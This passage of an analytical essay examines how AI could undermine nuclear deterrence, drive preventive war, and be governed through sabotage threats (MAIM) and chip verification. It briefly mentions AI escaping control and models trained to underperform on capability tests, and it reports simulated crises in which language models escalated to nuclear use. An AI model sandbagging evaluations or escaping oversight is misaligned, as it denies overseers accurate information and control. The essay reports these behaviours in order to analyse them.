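An enemy could also avoid the defence. Fearon suggests hypersonic missiles that change course at random, underwater drones released near ports, and small bombs smuggled in along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

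One can always imagine an AI that defeats these measures too. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would overcome deterrence, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. Evidence about decoys or submarines cannot count against a scenario in which AI may have any power that physics allows.

### Where deterrents are weakest

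In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today more because of cost than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s, and imagines interceptors at $100,000 each. The country leading in AI could then build interceptors, radar satellites and underwater drones faster than its rival could add missiles.

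The figures don't quite support this. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold, and a tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. In the accounts of the two rocket companies that Pimpale uses, research and administration are about half to 70 percent of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two to three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale thinks possible because much of the price of specialised components also pays for engineering. The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is doubtful while Chinese AI trails American AI by only months.

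Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Pimpale proposes satellites that spot the faint wakes of moving submarines, lasers that can detect them up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and drones that follow whatever the satellites find. Some of these sensors would have to operate in waters the enemy patrols, where it could sabotage them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. But a deterrent at sea can weaken for years before its owner adapts. For part of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, helped by their noise and the narrow passages they had to use.

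A twenty-year forecast also depends on how fast science advances. In *AI and International Security*, published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. That would bring a century of progress by 2040, before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. They offer this as an illustration and stress how uncertain it is.

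Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, because picking out trucks in satellite images is something AI already does well. In most published models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where a launcher might be. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite saw it half an hour ago, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If satellites see it every three minutes, the area shrinks to 13 square kilometres. But the truck keeps moving while the missile is in the air, and during a ten-minute flight it could reach any point in an area of about 140 square kilometres. The attacker would have to cover that area unless it could redirect the warhead on the way. Driving twice as fast would quadruple the area, though the truck has to stay on usable ground. Netting over roads, decoy trucks and attacks on satellites would also help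 the launcher survive.

Command networks are the most uncertain case. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and AI is already very good at finding software flaws. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. A successful hack would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response even if its leaders were dead.

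Small arsenals are in much more danger than large ones. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, it has an 82 percent chance of destroying all 20 targets in a small arsenal, but only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200 in a larger one. Any weapons that survived would also face missile defences that a larger retaliatory attack would overwhelm. North Korea shows what a deterrent can do for a poor country, but its deterrent is also one of the first that AI might threaten. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy would only have to find that one.

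### How much damage a leader would accept

Whether an imperfect first strike capability would matter is a political question. The most common view among academics is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed damage limitation instead, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI could change the balance without making a perfect strike possible. If both sides believed that the United States would suffer much less in a nuclear war, its threats to escalate would be more credible, and it could bid higher in Fearon's auction.

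Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) with Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's output showing that it had found every Chinese weapon. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union during that time. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because it concerns one government that had just finished a world war and had few bombs.

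### Short windows and dangerous countermeasures

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive if AI improves gradually, because states can adapt with decoys and other fairly simple measures. They are less confident about a very fast takeoff, in which AI becomes superhuman within weeks or months. The outcome would then depend on whether the leading state could turn new AI into military capability before its rivals changed their forces.

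Rivals would see some preparations coming, because filling the oceans with sensors or building tens of thousands of interceptors takes years and is hard to hide. But software that finds launchers in satellite images the leader already collects could improve overnight without outsiders knowing. Such a secret advance seems the most likely way for a brief window to open, although it would help much more against truck-mounted launchers than against submarines. The leader would still have to test the software, change its war plans and convince its politicians.

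Later work mostly shares this doubt about decisive advantage but does not rule such an advantage out. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that one is possible, and cite forthcoming work by Coates that finds it unlikely. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts, none of whom was confident they could predict AI's effects.

Even if deterrence survives, the measures that save it may be dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears for its command network may let junior officers launch weapons, and one that fears a surprise attack may fire on a false radar warning. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could be stolen or detonate by accident. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore secure retaliation would also bring risks. States may take these steps because of what they expect AI to do, well before AI has those abilities. *Artificial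 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats such beliefs as a separate influence on how much risk governments take when they put AI into nuclear systems. Fear of a coming first strike could also give a state a reason to start a war.

### What a leader could gain while deterrence holds

Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. A state that led in AI could still take much that others would not run that risk to defend. It could defeat countries without nuclear weapons, except where an ally's nuclear guarantee deterred it. Fearon expects that it might also seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Or it could make a series of small gains, none worth a nuclear crisis, that together left its rival much weaker.

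With faster growth, the leader could set technical standards, buy other countries' support and shut rivals out of markets. This would probably work better on third countries than on nuclear-armed opponents, since Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against such opponents as mixed at best. The leader would also face the limits that the United States faced in Vietnam, where it lost despite overwhelming technological superiority.

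Economic growth might eventually affect deterrence. Fearon's claim that a small economy can be safe depends on countermeasures being cheap, as netting and decoy trucks are. If Pimpale is right that AI will make it cheaper to find and destroy weapons than to protect them, a state will need a large economy, or good AI of its own, to keep its second-strike capability. A leading state could then wear down a poorer rival without attacking, by repeatedly forcing it to replace its submarines, launchers and communications.

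## Power shifts and the incentive for preventive war

A state that expects a rival to wear it down or far surpass it has a reason to start a preventive war, which is a war fought now because the state expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes this from a preemptive war, in which a state attacks because it thinks its enemy is about to. Preventive war is usually illegal, though preemptive war may be legal.

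### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can foresee its likely result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff, so they disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but no higher authority can stop it from demanding better ones once it is stronger. The declining state may then choose war over a deal that both would prefer if it could last.

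Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Patell and Guest cite his work as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even if both sides have complete information. Better intelligence and clearer communication would not prevent such a war.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to its holder in every period, and the winner of a war would keep it for good. One state is declining and would win a war with probability 0.6 now, but only 0.3 later. Each side would lose 0.1 in every period from the start of a war onward because of the damage it does.

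By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in every period. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 now, because the rising state has only the whole prize to offer. Later, the rising state could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it will not settle for less than 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the declining state. If its leaders care about n later periods, they compare:

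War now: 0.5 × (1 + n)

Peace: at most 1 + 0.4n

War is better if n is more than five. The rising state cannot prevent it even by giving up the whole prize today, because what the declining state fears is the later periods. Other assumptions give different results:

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Cost of war to each side | Later periods needed for war to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
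| 0.6 | 0.3, after one period | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, after six equal steps | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 0.1, after one period | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, after one period | 0.5 | War never pays |

A larger shift makes war worthwhile sooner. A slower shift gives the rising state more time to make concessions, since it can give up the whole prize for six periods instead of one. War can be worthwhile only if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined costs. In the first row, the chance falls by 0.3 and the costs total 0.2. In the last row, the costs total 1, and a probability cannot fall by more than that.

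The table assumes that the declining state will get the best terms the rising state would accept without going to war. If it instead expects the worst terms, which give it only 0.2 in each later period of the first example, two later periods are enough to make war worthwhile. Even the war in the last row would be worthwhile if ten later periods counted. But once war costs 0.6 or more, as a large nuclear war surely would, fighting now is no better than losing the whole prize, so war isn't worthwhile whatever terms the declining state expects.

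The example assumes that there are only two states, both know the odds, the shift in power is certain, and a war settles the dispute permanently. In practice, a defeated rival can rebuild, a war can end in stalemate, and the expected decline may never come. These complications mostly make waiting more attractive than it is in the example.

### What AI changes

AI could make a shift in power larger and faster. If a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage, the declining state would have almost no chance of winning a later war. If AI sped up its own development enough to produce that advantage within months, the rising state would have little time to offer concessions.

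Nuclear weapons weaken the incentive for preventive war in two ways. They make attacking now very dangerous, and they limit what a stronger rival can demand later. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AI, and concludes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that governments therefore have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. But if a state expected AI to destroy its deterrent, nuclear weapons would discourage it from preventive war only by making an attack now dangerous.

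Fearon also points out that AI-driven hacking may make leaders less willing to start a war. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. This holds only if the two sides are about equally good at hacking.

Both the leader and the follower in AI may have reasons to attack. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might strike to keep its rivals from getting it. Instead of starting a war, either state could sabotage the other's AI projects, which would cost far less and might still prevent or delay the shift in power.

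### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In Delaney's summary of the argument (*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, 2025), great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will use force to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's attempt to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or failed. The state might use the superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore threaten to disrupt the project, with measures escalating from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres and power supplies, and this threat would deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction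 (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the great powers are already approaching it. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

If MAIM worked, it would avoid the commitment problem. A rising state would not have to promise to use superintelligence gently, because it would never be the only state that had it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds that the two sides would slow each other's progress instead of racing.

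Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in what triggers a response. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state must act before it suffers any harm, against research that may look like ordinary commercial work. The threat works only if the state can detect a rival's bid for AI dominance in time and stop it without starting a wider war.

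#### Seeing the attempt

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption that there is some level of AI progress rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter systems. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which developers let AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. This is a more definite trigger than "superintelligence", but it could still happen gradually. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

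#### Stopping it

Sabotage would have to do lasting damage to be effective. Mueller expects the American AI industry to be hard to cripple because it is large and varied. China has far less compute, so an attack of the same size would destroy a much larger share of it. The threat of sabotage may therefore be greater for China than for the United States.

One successful attack might also achieve little. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so an attack that delayed American labs by that long could let China catch up, but it would not stop either country from building superintelligence later. To prevent that, each side would have to be able to keep attacking while the other repaired the damage and improved its defences.

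#### Keeping it limited

Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. But *Against racing to AGI* argues that better surveillance and security may make the milder options useless. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM works best if sabotage is strong enough to stop a project and mild enough not to start a war. It isn't clear that any form of attack is both. A hidden flaw in a training run might only delay a project by weeks, while a missile attack on dozens of data centres would look like the start of a war. Even a limited strike would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

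#### Whether states would act in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney are sceptical of the strategy. AI Frontiers reports that they and Abecassis all argue that states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will know what is at stake, and that an intelligence recursion would alarm even a country's allies, because they too would suffer if the AI escaped control.

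The reply is fairly convincing if recursive self-improvement is sudden and visible, but less so if progress is gradual and officials have no strong reason to act in any particular month. It does identify a motive for attack that has little to do with the commitment problem. Even a state that fully trusted its rival's intentions might want to stop a project it thought the rival could not control.

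### Why states may not strike

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They may not be able to destroy a rival's programme, and they would hesitate to start a war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think it could do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, partly because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

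Mueller adds reasons why China in particular might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American labs, and an attack would destroy what they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Uncertainty is another reason to wait. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gives each an even chance, and treats them as independent, it faces a 1 in 8 chance of the outcome it fears. In their model, it should attack only if

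q × V > c

where q is that chance, V is the harm from domination and c is the cost of fighting. With q at 1/8, domination would have to be more than eight times as bad as the war. Few leaders would think that of a nuclear war that might destroy their country.

But a covert cyberattack costs very little, so the same calculation could easily favour launching one. Mueller likewise thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest conflicts to deter, and small, deniable attacks will be harder. A small attack can still lead to a larger conflict if the victim discovers who did it.

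### Beliefs and three ways to avert an attack

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than what AGI can really do. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a government that thinks otherwise may attack. Conversely, a real shift in power will not cause a preventive war if nobody sees it coming.

For this reason, Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. That is difficult for the United States because many of the claims about AGI come from AI companies and their backers, who have a motive to exaggerate to attract investment.

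Mueller groups the measures that could prevent an attack into three approaches:

- Protect and preempt. A state can harden its data centres, hide them, spread them out and prepare to rebuild, so that an attack looks futile. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still choose whatever remains exposed. The approach can also include attacking the rival's weapons first, which risks the war it is supposed to prevent.
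- Threaten and respond. A state can threaten retaliation, which may be cheaper if it already has strong armed forces. Threats work poorly against an attacker that expects to stay hidden. An equal response against the attacker's AI industry may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own programme to stop the leader's.
- Reassure and reward. A state can make the status quo more attractive than an attack, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans. Mueller's example of what can happen without this is Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of desperation. But reputations change slowly, and a state can break its promises.

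These approaches can conflict. Openness reassures a rival but also helps it choose targets. A state that protected its data centres perfectly would be safe from sabotage, but it would also remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. Mueller favours measures with few of these drawbacks, including spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks, along with talks between the United States and China on shared risks.

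Mueller is fairly optimistic that deterrence will hold, since wars between states have been rare for eighty years and leaders seldom take large risks knowingly. But his view depends on AGI not arriving before the 2030s and taking more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. A faster change would be more dangerous. In the example, war became worthwhile after six later periods when the shift was sudden, but only after 36 when it was gradual.

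### Can a leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest try to address the commitment problem by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They call this strategy restraint, and argue that it would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

The promise is hard to believe because breaking it might bring gains from dominance far larger than any penalty, and because a government with good intentions today might abandon them or lose office once it had that much power.

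In the model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, since a dominant state would have little need of other countries' goodwill. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would pay the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

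More conventional proposals include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Congress could also take more control over the use of force. A 2014 bill to do this covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

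Other proposals go much further, and Patell and Guest consider them speculative:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.
- It could build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that it had no others and could not fool the sensors.
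- It could install a mechanism that disabled its own data centres or weapons if it launched a first strike. A false alarm, or an enemy who faked one, could then disarm it.

The chips might also be a weak guarantee, because a country made rich by AI might not miss them or might be strong enough to take them back.

Patell and Guest concede that a rival would be hard to reassure if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. A rival with doubts would need less reassurance. If it lowered its estimate of the chance that the United States would abuse such an advantage from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4, the overall risk in the earlier calculation would fall from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16. Domination would then have to be more than sixteen times as bad as war to justify an attack.

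However, some of these measures could backfire. Other states might take special rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. Promises about how the United States would use superintelligence would also not reassure a state that mainly feared an AI nobody could control.

### Simulated crises between language models

Some researchers have begun to study power shifts by letting AI models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

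Two of the seven scenarios involved a rising power and a declining one. Payne reports that in all of these games, the models' output mentioned windows of opportunity closing and the need to act before the balance shifted. Payne concludes that the results support power transition theory.

This is weak support, because the instructions already contained much of the theory. They told the declining power that looking weak would speed up its decline and that backing down would bring challenges around the world. They told the rising power that this was its moment. One model justified an attack by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". No scenario presented the same crisis without the power shift, so the results can't show how much difference the shift made.

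GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended war games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated, but it won six of the eight that had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. This resembles the reasoning of a state that thinks it is about to lose its last chance to act. But most of the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime, so the deadlines may not have caused all of the change.

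At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a rule simulating accidents made GPT-5.2's action more extreme than the one it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. No model had a population to lose or an election to face. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Newer models have since replaced all three that played.

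The results are therefore evidence of how certain models behave in one game, and they reveal very little about what governments would do. They could become relevant if officials asked such models for advice in a crisis. The wording of the request might then affect the answer. A model may recommend escalation only because the request described the country as in decline and said it must not look weak.

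## Uncertainty about which state is ahead

A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides agree about who is stronger. States may also fight because they disagree about who is stronger, and AI gives them more to disagree about. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how rational leaders can hold conflicting estimates of their relative power, and why talking may not resolve the disagreement.

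### How both sides can expect to win

Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects a war to be worth $30 and would prefer any split that gives it more. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent, as they would if each put its chances at 75 percent.

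The more damage a war would do, the more the two sides can overestimate their chances of winning and still have a deal they both prefer to fighting. Their two estimates can't add up to more than 2, so overconfidence alone can't rule out a deal if war would do each side damage worth at least half of what is at stake. A large nuclear war would surely do more damage than that, so overconfidence is most dangerous when leaders expect a war to stay limited.

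Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of their relative strength. Leaders disagree because each knows things about their own state's weapons, plans and allies that the other doesn't. In principle they could share this information, agree on the odds and find a deal, but Fearon argues that they often don't because each has reasons to mislead the other. A weak state can get better terms by pretending to be strong, so its rival learns little from any claim of strength. A strong state may hide its strength because an enemy that knew about it could prepare.

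In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia, believing itself stronger, rejected the compromises Japan offered. Japan could not correct Russia's misjudgment, because the Russians would not have believed assurances alone, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them stop it.

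States can also misjudge how willing a rival is to fight. With the same $100 and even odds, suppose a war would cost a tough defender $10 and a weak one $40. A demand for $60 is safe, since even a tough defender could expect only $40 from a war. A demand for $90 succeeds only against a weak defender. A tough one would fight, leaving the challenger with an expected $30. The challenger therefore gains by demanding $90 rather than $60 if it thinks the defender is more likely to be weak than tough. A tough defender can't prevent this by announcing that it would fight, because a weak one would announce the same. Mobilising troops would be more convincing but would itself raise the risk of war.

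*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly decides which disputes end in war. Uncertainty about AI could therefore make war more likely without making any particular war predictable.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Spy satellites can reveal how many missile silos a country has, but not the software behind much of its strength in AI. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even published test scores give conflicting estimates of how far China lags behind the United States, and none measures how well either country's armed forces can use its models.

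Published scores also cover only the models that outsiders can test. A developer may keep a stronger model for its own use, or a government may adapt one in secret. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect commercial motives to keep most breakthroughs public, but warn that states could use visible commercial work to hide military work.

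Cyber capabilities, like Japan's war plan, work only while they stay hidden. A state that revealed an intrusion to prove its strength would lose its access once the victim fixed the vulnerability. Each side may therefore know which enemy networks it has entered but not which of its own the enemy has entered, so both could honestly estimate a 75 percent chance of winning.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's ideas to the approach to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. But poor information could make that problem worse, because a state that cannot tell how advanced its rival's AI is may assume that the rival is about to overtake it permanently.

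### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when everyone expects it but nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and limits and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The dangerous period before AGI would be shorter if AGI arrived sooner and rivals could follow each other's progress. Kreps thinks published test results, visible data centres and some disclosure about new models would let governments update their expectations without full openness.

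Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. They could run separate systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, which would let them compare results without revealing how the systems worked.

The Cold War comparison only partly supports this argument. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962 happened after both sides had hydrogen bombs, so the bomb's arrival had not ended the ambiguity. Better information and years of experience probably did more to end it.

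Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners to stay ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. In 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of this change, but points out that companies were still releasing models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found.

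Haste could also add to the uncertainty that Kreps wants to reduce. If a company neglects security, its government cannot be sure that a rival hasn't stolen the company's best model. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than leaders can understand what is happening.

Kreps and Brundage agree that openness would help, but disagree about whether states that are racing would provide it. Kreps has to assume they would, although she concedes that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive. She must also assume that a shorter period of uncertainty is safer, even though changes come faster during it. Brundage has to assume that rivals would use extra time to make AI safer, and that they could agree on standards and check compliance. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its rivals, which suggests that competition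 does discourage openness.

Their timelines also affect the case for racing. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, a long wait that racing could shorten. Brundage expects computers to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If that is right, racing could shorten the wait very little and would leave less time to develop ways of checking what rivals are doing.

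### The arms-control dead zone and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states could verify compliance with an agreement to limit AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses of AI look alike, so an inspector would have to examine the software and data closely to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so an inspection that thorough would reveal commercial and military secrets.

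Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is mostly separate from other military technology, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a cargo ship fitted with missiles could pass for an ordinary cargo ship.

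They propose that states should deliberately make military AI recognisable. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, because governments had different priorities for each. The difference made the missiles easier to identify, although nobody had chosen it for that reason.

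Vaynman and Volpe describe a "cartel," a small group of leading states and companies that would set rules for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and keep records that people can audit. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments are large customers and could exclude those that refused. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

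A watermark identifies only a system whose owner has declared it, so it would not reveal an unmarked model used to look for flaws in another country's power grid. Searching civilian systems for such models would again risk exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also specify in a footnote that the cartel can work only if secret advantages are small and short-lived and the first state to reach AGI does not gain an overwhelming lead. The cartel would therefore be least likely to work if one state did gain such a lead, which is the outcome rivals fear most.

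### What hardware on AI chips could prove

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a way to inspect AI without exposing secrets. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor.
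2. The processor keeps track of what the AI chip does. When a developer trains a model on thousands of chips, their guarantee processors exchange authenticated messages and combine their records.
3. The processors sign a statement with secret keys, such as "this model used less than a certain amount of compute". The statement does not reveal the exact amount, the data or the model.
4. The rival checks the signature. If anyone has tried to open a case, sensors will have triggered the deletion of its key, and possibly disabled the AI chip too.

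Such hardware could prove roughly where a chip is, how much compute went into a model, or that a set of chips had never trained a model above some limit. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training job unless several governments had approved it.

The system would help more with secrecy than with telling uses apart. A processor might record that a model was searching for software flaws, but the record wouldn't show whether the owner planned to repair or exploit them.

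Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheater slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be under 10 percent. That many devices might be enough to steal a model but probably not to train a leading one.

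### What a balance-of-power guarantee would promise

A balance-of-power guarantee would assure a group of major states that AI development will not significantly change the balance among them, because none of them may get too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie describe seven versions, each with its own difficulties:

| What states would agree to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limit the compute, data or size of each model | Better algorithms achieve more with the same inputs |
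| Limit total data-centre compute | Better algorithms still give an advantage |
| Limit measured capabilities | Developers can train models to do badly on tests |
| Share access to leading models | Automatic enforcement is hard without a trusted third party |
| Let rivals veto new training runs or switch off compute | A veto aimed only at risky projects is hard to design |
| Do all frontier work in one shared project | States must give up their own projects |
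| Limit the size of armed forces | AI might add military power without new weapons |

States would also have to agree on which balance to preserve. A freeze on compute at present levels would protect the American lead, while equal limits would require the United States to give it up.

A leading state would probably prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it keep pulling ahead if it promised not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Rivals might have to monitor its entire research system to verify that it was keeping this promise. If it later developed a threatening technology that nobody had foreseen, they might be too weak to object.

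Petrie and colleagues also report a simple model of when states would keep to an agreement. The agreement would hold if a cheat had at most a 75 percent chance of winning the resulting race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance. A rough calculation gives the same result. If the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, about the same as keeping the agreement. At the same odds, a state that valued dominance at three times the existing balance would cheat.

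### What remains unbuilt or evadable

Some of the parts exist, including chips that encrypt their work and can attest to their settings. Petrie and colleagues thought in 2025 that hardware able to resist a determined government could take several years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most such mechanisms were still concepts or early designs, and far fewer were ready to deploy.

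Location checks are the chip verification method closest to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server could send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that international agreements might need later.

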